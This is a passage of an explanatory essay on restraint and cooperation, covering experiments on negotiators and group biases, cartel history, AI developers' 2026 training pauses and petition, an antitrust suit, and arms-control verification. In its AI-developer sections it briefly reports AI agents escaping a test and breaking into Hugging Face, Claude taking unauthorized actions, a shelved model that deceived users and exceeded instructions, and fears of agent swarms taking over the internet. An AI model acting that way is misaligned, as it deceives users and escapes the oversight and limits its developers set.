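Selfish representatives did not usually cause the disaster, because the others often made up the shortfall. If one of six individuals gives nothing, the other five can still reach the target by giving €24 each, which leaves them with €16. If those five also give nothing, they keep their €40 only one time in ten, for an average of €4. Even if two players give nothing, the other four do better by giving €30 each. Milinski and colleagues call players extortioners if they consistently give less than the others, but the others still have an interest in reaching the target.

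Fair players learned to make up for them. The table shows in how many of the fifteen sets they covered the whole shortfall:

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six individuals | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Six representatives | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| Eighteen individuals | 5 | 7 | 7 |

Over the three games, representatives contributed a significantly smaller share of the target than the six individuals did. But in the second and third games they reached the target somewhat more often than the eighteen individuals, although this difference was not significant. Sending representatives may therefore help if the alternative is a negotiation with too many participants.

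Extortion works less well in a prisoner's dilemma. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), people played against either an extortionate or a generous opponent. They refused to cooperate fully with extortioners, even though this cost them money, and extortion earned less than generosity. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that extortion succeeded only in games where it was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, attempts at extortion destroyed cooperation.

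Punishment may not work if a player has something else to gain by coming out ahead, as the title of Becks and Milinski (2019) states: *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*. Re-election is arguably such a gain.

One player's failure to cooperate is also easier to offset in the threshold game than in many restraint dilemmas. A country can cover another's shortfall by contributing more money, but a state can't undo its rival's new weapon by showing more restraint itself.

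A negotiator who answers to voters plays what the political scientist Robert Putnam called a two-level game, where a deal has to satisfy people at home as well as the other side. In the model from *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023), hawks are better placed than doves to reopen an agreement after an election, because the other side believes only a hawk's threat to abandon it. But if voters choose candidates based on what they expect them to do next, this advantage can lead hawks to reject deals that would benefit both sides, and in extreme cases to accept worse deals than doves would.

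### How experienced negotiators bargain

Milinski and colleagues' representatives were students in an unfamiliar role. *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining* (LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues, 2014) compared 132 college students with 102 people who had an average of 21 years' experience in international diplomacy or policy strategy. The experienced group included former members of the US House of Representatives, former State Department and Treasury officials, and senior corporate strategists.

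Both samples, elites and students, played the ultimatum game over a $100 lottery prize. Everyone made an offer and stated the smallest amount they would accept. Participants knew they were playing others from their own sample.

| | Average offer | Average minimum demand |
|---|---|---|
| Students | $39 | $25 |
| Elites | $43 | $31 |

Both differences are statistically significant, and on both measures elites departed further than students from the prediction for selfish players in this game. This is puzzling because the elites were also more patient and reasoned more strategically, and people with those traits generally demanded less.

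Experience is a possible explanation, since the elites who had worked longest made the highest offers and demands. They were also the oldest, but age made no such difference among 1,007 people recruited from an online labour market. LeVeck and colleagues do not claim that experience causes the higher demands. People who insist on equal terms may be more likely to stay in such careers.

The elites' higher demands do not make them more cooperative, because refusing an offer leaves both sides with nothing. Negotiators like these may reach equal agreements easily but have trouble accepting unequal ones. LeVeck and colleagues see the same pattern in climate talks, where poor countries have rejected agreements they considered unfair even though almost any agreement would leave them better off. However, a former member of Congress who turns down a share of a $100 lottery prize gives up very little.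 The researchers found no effect of income, but they describe their check as crude.

In Bornstein and Yaniv's experiments, groups of three students offered less than individual students did, whereas here individual experienced negotiators offered more than students. Neither result shows what a committee of experienced negotiators would do.

### Patience, strategic skill and support for treaties

Much the same research team examined whether people's traits affect their support for international agreements. In *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation* (2014), Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues asked 509 students and 92 elites how likely they would be to join an imaginary trade treaty. Each country would gain more from joining if others joined too, much as in a stag hunt. Some people, chosen at random, read that an independent body would punish violations, while the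 rest read that the treaty had no formal punishment.

The researchers used six guessing games to measure strategic skill. They distinguished people who guessed more or less at random, people who responded to random guesses, and people who expected others to do that and thought at least one step further. To measure patience, they offered people twenty choices between $100 within 30 days and a larger sum within 60 days.

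Among students, enforcement raised willingness to join by about 5 percentage points. The most strategic students were about 11 points more willing to join than those who guessed at random, and they more often mentioned in their comments that their decision might influence other countries. Patience had no clear effect on willingness to join, but patient students preferred to negotiate with more countries at once, despite the warning that this would complicate bargaining. Enforcement and strategic skill together explained only about 4% of the variation in willingness to join.

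When the treaty had no enforcement, elites were about 10 points more willing to join than students. Enforcement, patience and strategic skill had similar effects in both groups, though a sample of 92 could miss small differences.

Strategic skill favoured cooperation here because joining gave others a reason to join, but it doesn't in every game. Hafner-Burton and colleagues warn that researchers who experiment on students could underestimate officials' willingness to cooperate in situations of this kind and overestimate it in others. Most of the elites reasoned only one step ahead, far less than the backward induction needed for unravelling.

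Nobody in this experiment gained or lost anything by joining the treaty, and the elites were not a random sample. The researchers recruited them through professional contacts and personal introductions, and almost 20% of those they approached took part. When they sent the same invitation to congressional staff who did not know their laboratory, nobody responded. The elites in the bargaining experiment also came through the team's contacts and had the same average experience, so the two samples probably overlap, and the two results should not count as independent evidence about officials in general.

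### Do officials respond differently from the public?

A much broader comparison gives less reason to think officials are unusual. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 26 studies that had run the same experiment on political elites and on ordinary people or students. The studies tested 162 treatments, meaning changes to what people read or faced. The two groups' responses differed by a statistically significant amount for 39 treatments (24%). After a correction for the number of comparisons, 19 differences (12%) remained significant.

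Kertzer also compared elite and public opinion on 1,504 foreign policy questions in surveys from 1975 to 2018. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.38 to 0.80, depending on the year, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after he adjusted for demographic differences. Many gaps in attitudes come from "basic compositional differences" rather than from expertise, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020).

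Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, agree with Kertzer about opinions but are less convinced by the experiments. After they removed placebos and unsuitable cases and combined similar treatments, they found only 28 treatments that significantly affected the public and 30 that significantly affected elites. A treatment that affects neither group can't show whether they respond differently. Of the treatments that affected the public, 43% had a significantly different effect on elites. Of those that affected elites, 63% had a significantly different effect on the public.

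Those higher percentages probably overstate the differences. Selecting treatments that had a significant effect on one sample favours those whose effect on that sample looked large by chance, which is enough to make the samples appear to differ. But the original 12% probably understates the differences, because many of the elite samples were too small to detect moderate ones.

Kertzer's result is compatible with LeVeck and colleagues' because it concerns how people respond to a change, not how they behave to begin with. Suppose enforcement raises support for a treaty from 50% to 55% among students and from 60% to 65% among officials. By Kertzer's method, the two groups would not differ, although officials are 10 points more supportive with or without enforcement. Hafner-Burton and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Experiments with students may therefore be a better guide to what increases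 or reduces cooperation than to how much officials will cooperate.

Even if officials want different policies from the public because they are older or better educated, governments will still act on the officials' preferences. The demographic explanation matters mainly for prediction, because it implies that officials from a different background would choose differently even with the same expertise.

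Officials' circumstances may also matter more than holding office. In five experiments, Bram, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Dallas, found that local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. Willingness was strongest among committed ideologues, politicians in highly competitive districts and people who saw their opponents as especially threatening.

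### Advisers and hawkish biases

Elizabeth Saunders points out in *No Substitute for Experience* (2017) that groups make most foreign policy decisions, and that their members usually have different amounts of experience. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne tested whether advisers correct a leader's mistakes, using three large experiments on habits of thought that can make conflict more likely.

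One of these habits, reactive devaluation, is to think less of a proposal because the other side made it. A government with this bias might reject an offer of mutual restraint that it would have liked had its own diplomats suggested it. Another, the intentionality bias, is to assume that harm was deliberate, which can lead a government to retaliate for an accident. The third is to take greater risks when facing losses. Someone who would rather have $50 than an even chance of $100 may still prefer an even chance of losing $100 to a certain loss of $50.

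Groups showed these biases as strongly as individuals did. Hierarchical groups did not differ significantly from groups whose members decided as equals. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Wayne told the Harvard Gazette, in *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), that the results challenge "the idea of groups as a panacea for improving decision-making". Kertzer thought group deliberation would be unlikely to make Vladimir Putin less willing to take risks after early setbacks in Ukraine.

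The results fit the earlier evidence that groups reason better mainly when one member can prove the right answer to the others, as in the Linda problem. Nobody can prove in the same way that a rival's offer is sincere or that an incident was an accident. If all members share a bias, discussion gives them little reason to doubt it. Hafner-Burton and colleagues also argue that when a decision depends on judgment, who is in the room strongly affects the outcome. They cite the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, where the leaders of just five countries brokered the main agreement.

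The result on risk is harder to reconcile with Gong and colleagues' experiments, in which groups facing uncertain losses paid for protection more often than individuals did. The difference may be because their players could lose real money and expected blame if a gamble failed, whereas nobody loses anything in an experiment's foreign policy scenario. Real advisers do face blame, but it may push them in either direction, since they can also be blamed for trusting a rival who then cheats.

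## What companies have done: cartels and the AI developers

Cartels are the best-documented case of rival companies holding back together. Their members agree to keep prices up or output down. Each could earn more by quietly undercutting the others, but all would earn less if everyone did so. Most countries ban cartels because they make customers pay more. The members' dilemma is close to the one in the experiments, except that the players are organisations with a great deal of money at stake.

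### How long cartels last

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed research on cartels in many industries and periods. Cartels lasted about five years on average, but many collapsed within a year, while others survived for a decade or more.

A standard calculation shows what the members are up against. Suppose N identical firms share a profit equally, and a firm that cuts its price slightly takes all of the profit until the others notice. After that, competition drives everyone's profit to zero. If the others take k periods to notice, and δ is the chance that the market continues for another period, staying in the cartel pays when

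δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/N.

The table gives the lowest chance of continuing at which the cartel holds together.

| Firms | Others notice after one period | Others notice after four periods |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 84% |
| 5 | 80% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | 97% |

Cheating becomes more tempting as a cartel gains members, because each has a smaller share to lose. Slow detection matters as much. Two firms that take four periods to notice cheating must value future profits more to sustain a cartel than five firms that notice at once.

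Yet Levenstein and Suslow found that cheating broke up cartels only occasionally. New firms entering the market were a bigger threat, and so were changes in demand or costs that forced members to renegotiate their shares. Their later study of international cartels, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), found that cartels lasted longer if they had a plan for compensating members when sales shifted. Those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to fall apart. Retaliation may have caused the collapse, but a failing cartel also has more cheating to retaliate against.

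### Meetings, monitoring and punishment

In *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (2001), Genesove and Mullin studied detailed notes from American sugar refiners' weekly meetings in the 1920s and 1930s. The refiners standardised their terms of business, rather than fixing prices directly, so that a secret discount would stand out. They used the meetings to adapt the rules, to warn each other of moves that might look like cheating, and to decide whether someone had cheated. Some refiners did cheat, but the others retaliated only mildly. This resembles the Konstanz experiment, where players who couldn't see each other's choices kept cooperating if they could talk before every round.

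Other cartels used money instead of threats. *How Do Cartels Operate?* (Harrington, 2006) describes chemical producers who compared their sales figures regularly. In the citric acid cartel, a company that had sold more than its quota had to buy from those that had sold less. These purchases removed the gain from overselling without starting a price war.

The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes mostly from cartels that the authorities caught. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing: The Probability of Getting Caught*, estimated that American cartels had a 13% to 17% chance of being caught in a given year, but the estimate applies only to cartels that were eventually caught. The most successful cartels may never have been discovered, and attempts that failed at the first conversation left few records. Cartels that kept minutes are also easier to prosecute, so the known cases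 may exaggerate how much formal organisation matters.

Legal cartels avoid part of this problem. *Cartels Uncovered* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2018) used records from Finnish manufacturing between 1951 and 1990, when cartels were legal, to estimate that almost every industry had one by the end of the period. Companies can therefore hold back together when the law permits it and restraint is profitable.

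Restraint is less obviously profitable for AI developers than for cartel members. A cartel raises its members' earnings as soon as prices go up, whereas a slower AI race would cost developers revenue now and make a disaster less likely later. Every company would benefit from the lower risk, whether or not it had slowed down.

### The petition

AI developers have a much shorter record of restraint. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to halt work on new models if they outpaced its safety measures, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. In June, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for rules that would bind everyone. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed mandatory testing by outsiders and a government power to block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft.

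In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed within days. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It does not yet ask anyone to slow down. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

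The employers' reactions differed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, as Axios reports. Google made no immediate statement, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), although the chief strategy officer of its AI company, Google DeepMind, signed. Two weeks earlier, DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had proposed an international body with the power to slow the industry. Meta's chief scientist had also signed, but Mark Zuckerberg, who runs the company, published an objection on the day of the petition, arguing that talk of AI doom and centralised control was itself more dangerous.

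The petition is not binding, but if the race is a stag hunt, it could still give developers more confidence in each other. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, gave roughly this reason for signing. He wrote that the petition helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary, and that developers should start designing mechanisms for it without waiting for the government.

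### Two developers pause parts of their training

OpenAI was the first to slow down publicly. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI's own safety framework then required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports.

A week later, Anthropic said that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a further pause, described in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its newest models for two weeks. Liu's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold after that.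 Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (quoted in ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026).

On 1 September, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some work after its own incidents in July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks, along with some cybersecurity tests, and moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. Most of the training had resumed by the time of the disclosure.

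The timing suggests that the two companies were probably reacting to the same kind of shock, not that one was following the other's example. Both had just discovered that their models could break into other organisations' systems, and Anthropic's pause followed its own incidents in July. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that neither company was stopping.

The pauses had drawbacks for OpenAI. It estimated that its new monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work required, and Liu notes that investors were already disappointed with its growth. OpenAI's revenue had risen to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, while Anthropic's was over $11.5 billion. Altman still expected new models soon, and GPT-6 Astra came out in early September.

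Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted pacing that was predictable and verifiable across the industry instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

### Amodei's September essay and a shelved model

By 11 September, Altman had spoken at a staff meeting about a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. That weekend, Amodei (2026) made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that an extra year or two before models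 became that capable could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it well.

His plan had three steps:

- Each developer gives outside evaluators permanent access, roughly like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

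Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. The second and third steps depend on other parties. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, both responded favourably. Karpf objected that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and that the industry should not regulate itself. Critics of the July petition had suspected the opposite, that companies which had fallen behind were trying to change the rules. Neither suspicion shows that a slowdown would be a bad idea, but rivals may reasonably ask who would be ahead when it began.

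On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont 2026) describes the decision as part of a wider industry push to slow the development of autonomous systems.

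However, the decision is weak evidence of cooperation. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product and a legal risk, so a company that cared nothing about its rivals' behaviour might still shelve it. OpenAI also had other models to sell, including two it had launched in the previous week (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), and it released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

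### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would limit the pace of AI development and listed steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. One was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

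He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new leading model in research on making later models more capable.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a much lower estimate of the delay's effect. Modelling by Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay's length. Research continues while pretraining is delayed, so most progress is not lost. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

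The 14-day wait looks more useful in the same model. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants in law would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. Lifland's group favours a much longer pause.

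Amodei compares the delay with the gap between rivals, while Lifland compares it with the time left before AI becomes dangerous, so both could be right. If they are, Anthropic would be giving up a valuable part of its lead without making anyone much safer, and the delay would matter mainly for its influence on other companies.

### Is the delay leading by example?

Amodei bases his case for acting alone on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a developer that adopts a responsible practice attracts staff who care about it. Anthropic asks its recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Amodei says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people, though this is his own observation and he gives no figures.

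When an Ohio State group cooperated alone to lead by example, its opponent could easily see the sacrifice. Anthropic's delay is harder for rivals to interpret. One reader of StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and was moving the computers to later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose such a pretence. People had raised similar doubts about OpenAI's August pause, since outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has paused out of caution or because a training run has gone badly. Evaluators with inside access could settle such questions if they were free to publish their findings.

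How much the delay set Anthropic back is also uncertain. The evaluation organisation METR had recently found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that speed, six weeks without any progress would lose as much improvement as twelve weeks would have a year earlier, but Anthropic did not stop making progress. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but there is no sign that investors saw the delay as a serious loss.

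It is too early to know whether anyone will follow. At about the same time, OpenAI proposed shared safety thresholds that developers would have to pass before building more capable systems. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, and that each company would know under common rules what its rivals had to do. The proposal did not define the first threshold. As far as is publicly known, neither Google nor Meta had responded with its own delay by early December.

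Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises the more basic objection that Anthropic is itself racing to build superintelligence, and that its speed pushes others to race, whatever its safety practices encourage them to do. Amodei concedes that being ahead gives a company more influence over the others but also accelerates the field. He adds that a company can set an example from behind, though less effectively. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to race for first place, particularly because he considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low.

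A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends the strategy with hypothetical numbers. If AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it first and 60% when a rival does, Anthropic would make things worse by stopping alone. But every developer can reason this way, and if each trusts itself more than the others, none stops. Tan's model of the race points to the same problem.

### The lawsuit over an alleged slowdown agreement

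On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over the developers' public support for slowing down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports the subscribers' claim that statements by the companies' leaders amounted to an unlawful agreement between competitors. On this view, customers of a slower AI industry are in much the same position as customers of a cartel.

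American competition law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but a company may decide on its own to slow down, even if its rivals do the same. The subscribers therefore have to show that there was an agreement. The events of August seem to weaken their case, because Anthropic was publicly denying the need for a pause just before OpenAI announced one.

A genuine agreement would be less clearly legal, even if its purpose was safety. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Courts often allow joint safety standards that leave companies free to compete, but an agreed limit on how fast members may improve their products is closer to the engineers' ban on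 bidding.

The Associated Press reports that Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver from competition law to allow talks about safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust*, the US Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked competition experts about such waivers. Most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The history of cartels supports both sides of this dispute. Regular meetings and shared figures helped rival firms cooperate, and developers who fear a lawsuit have to do without them. But the same meetings would help developers keep prices high or shut out newcomers, and sophisticated cartels did work to keep newcomers out. If government officials or independent evaluators collected the information, the companies would not need to show it to each other, which might reduce that danger.

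### How the record compares with the experiments

Several conditions that helped players to cooperate in experiments hold only in part among AI developers:

| What helped in experiments | Situation of AI developers |
|---|---|
| Players saw each other's choices | Releases are public, but training is mostly secret |
| Opponents could talk freely | Leaders can publish essays, but private talks carry legal risks |
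| Many rounds remained | New models appear often, but AI that improves itself could end the race |
| A player could punish a defector safely | Speeding up in reply adds to everyone's danger |
| A single betrayal cost little | A few weeks' delay is affordable, but losing the race may not be |

Secrecy may be the easiest of these problems to reduce. A developer that sped up its training could go unnoticed until it released a model months later, and the cartel calculation shows how much slow detection increases the temptation to cheat. Amodei's embedded evaluators address this problem, but only at companies that admit them. They would not help with newcomers, who were a greater danger to cartels than cheating was.

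Pressure from colleagues made group members more competitive in the psychology experiments, but it may work differently at the AI developers, where over a thousand employees have said publicly that they want the option of slowing down. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without its August pause. Accountability to staff may favour restraint, while accountability to investors probably discourages it. But the chief executive makes the decision, as Zuckerberg's disagreement with his chief scientist shows.

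So far, the developers have behaved more like conditional cooperators than resilient ones. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", and says Anthropic would stop only if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. When Anthropic weakened its promise in February, it also resembled the players in the month-long experiment who began as firm cooperators and then gave up, although nobody outside the company knows how much its rivals' behaviour influenced the decision.

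No developer has clearly shown that it would keep holding back after others had taken advantage of its restraint. Anthropic was in a strong position when it announced its delay. OpenAI came closer in August, when it paused some of its training while a more successful rival said it had no need to pause. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a few weeks later, before anyone could see whether it would accept falling further behind.

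## What governments have done: arms control and the US–China talks on AI

Governments have been negotiating restraint for much longer than AI developers have. They have kept some arms-control agreements for decades and cheated on others almost from the start. Compliance has depended in large part on what each side believed about the other and what it could verify.

### What each superpower thought the other wanted

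During the Cold War, game theorists usually modelled the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. Plous (1985) tested this in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* by asking US senators what they wanted, along with "surrogate" Soviet elites who stood in for the Soviet leadership. He also studied both governments' public declarations.

The answers did not fit a prisoner's dilemma. Each side's first choice was for both to disarm, but each believed that the other's first choice was to arm alone. This is known as a perceptual dilemma. Hypothetical payoffs show how it works:

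| Outcome for one side | What it is really worth | What the rival thinks it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Both disarm | 3 | 2 |
| Arm alone | 2 | 3 |
| Both arm | 1 | 1 |
| Disarm alone | 0 | 0 |

The middle column is a stag hunt and the last column is a prisoner's dilemma. A government that believes the last column describes its rival expects the rival to arm in any case. It would then get 1 by arming and 0 by holding back, so it arms. The rival reasons the same way, and both get 1 when both wanted 3. Each also sees the other arming, which seems to confirm its suspicion, because a state may buy the same missiles whether it is frightened or aggressive.

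In a perceptual dilemma, unlike a real prisoner's dilemma, better information about the rival's wishes could lead a government to disarm. With these payoffs, a government should disarm once it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do so. But both sides have to stop misjudging each other. If Washington learns what Moscow really wants while Moscow still misjudges Washington, Moscow will arm, so Washington has to arm too.

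In a second paper, Plous (1987) tested how a state might escape such a dilemma. People played either a prisoner's dilemma or a perceptual dilemma against one of two strategies. One matched their moves throughout, and the other cooperated unconditionally at first and then matched. Matching alone kept people competing in both games. Starting with unconditional cooperation helped significantly more in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma, which makes sense because a one-sided concession is evidence of what a player wants. The Ohio State groups that led by example relied on much the same effect.

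The survey evidence is weaker than the logic, because politicians have good reason to tell a researcher that they favour disarmament, and substitutes for the Soviet leadership could not reveal what it privately wanted. NIPP (2021), an American think tank that works on nuclear strategy, rejects the related idea that American weapons programmes set off arms spirals. It argues that people who believe this misunderstand or ignore the history. If NIPP is right, American restraint would do little to change what a rival builds.

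### A treaty with inspectors and a treaty without

On 8 December 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two thirds of them Soviet. Inspectors watched the destruction and visited bases at short notice, and each country kept a permanent team at the gates of one of the other's missile plants.

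The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. According to the United States, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile later that decade. The US government made the accusation public in 2014, Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019.

The treaty held while the inspectors were there, and the alleged breach came after they had left. That doesn't prove that inspections prevented cheating, because relations between the two countries had also worsened. Both governments complained that other countries, especially China, could still build the missiles they had given up, a pressure similar to the one newcomers put on cartels.

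The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft it, signed it, and then expanded its secret weapons programme, partly under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible.

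Misperception may have contributed to the Soviet cheating. Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stockpile. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe the Americans had stopped and assumed their programme was continuing in secret. Without inspections, the United States had no good way to convince them otherwise. But Soviet commanders may have wanted the weapons anyway, and a Western government that had trusted the Soviet Union to keep its commitment would have been badly wrong.

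Besides the presence of inspectors, the two cases differ in the weapons themselves. Medium-range missiles are large, come from a few factories and have no civilian use, whereas equipment that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax. Negotiators spent years trying to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected their draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating and expose military and commercial secrets.

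### Why AI is hard to inspect

The same objection applies to AI. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control in their essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

A technology falls into this zone when its civilian and military versions are hard to tell apart without close inspection, and when it is so widespread in the economy and the armed forces that close inspection reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement. Nuclear energy is only a small part of most economies, and an inspector at a power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. To find out what an advanced AI model is for, an inspector might have to see its algorithms, its training data and how its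 owner uses it.

Vaynman and Volpe therefore want governments to make military AI easier to recognise instead of trying to limit AI as such. A "cartel" of leading states and companies could require military systems to carry digital watermarks, run on separate hardware or keep records of their reasoning that auditors can follow. Long-range missiles are a loose precedent. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed them in much the same way as space rockets. By the 1970s, they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos to protect them from attack, which had the side effect of making the two easy to tell apart.

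This could help states limit AI weapons but would do much less to slow a race to superintelligence, because a developer could lose control of a civilian model that no military rule covered. An agreement to slow the race would need to limit the computing power each side used for training, whatever the purpose. Such a limit might be easier to check, since the largest data centres are hard to hide. In his essay, Brundage mentions hardware that others could deactivate remotely if its owner broke the rules, though he warns that such controls would need careful design to protect privacy and security.

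### How dangerous it is to come second

Verification matters most if a government that cheated could dominate its rivals before anyone noticed. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that the winner of an AGI race could not dominate a rival that has nuclear weapons.

To do that, the winner would need either to destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or to stop almost every weapon fired in return. Destroying them all would require finding submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at the same time, in an operation that nobody can rehearse and that cheap decoys would make harder. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough to stop retaliation, because a desperate state could smuggle bombs into the other country in advance. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of the US population, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

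If Fearon is right, being first is worth less than many people assume, which makes restraint easier. In the LessWrong essay's model, the race is a stag hunt if the chance of doom exceeds W/(W+|D|). Halving W, the value of winning, from 10 to 5 lowers that threshold from 10% to about 5%. Restraint would also be less dangerous if a rival broke its promise and secretly raced ahead, because the state that held back would lose a great deal but could still deter an invasion.

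Fearon's argument has limits, some of which he states. It would fail if an AI could manipulate almost anyone's mind. The winner could still gain an advantage against countries without nuclear weapons, or in a fight over a place such as Taiwan. Explosive economic growth would be a large gain even without conquest. Fearon also says he has no considered view on AI systems that pursue their own goals, so he addresses the benefits of winning but not the danger of losing control.

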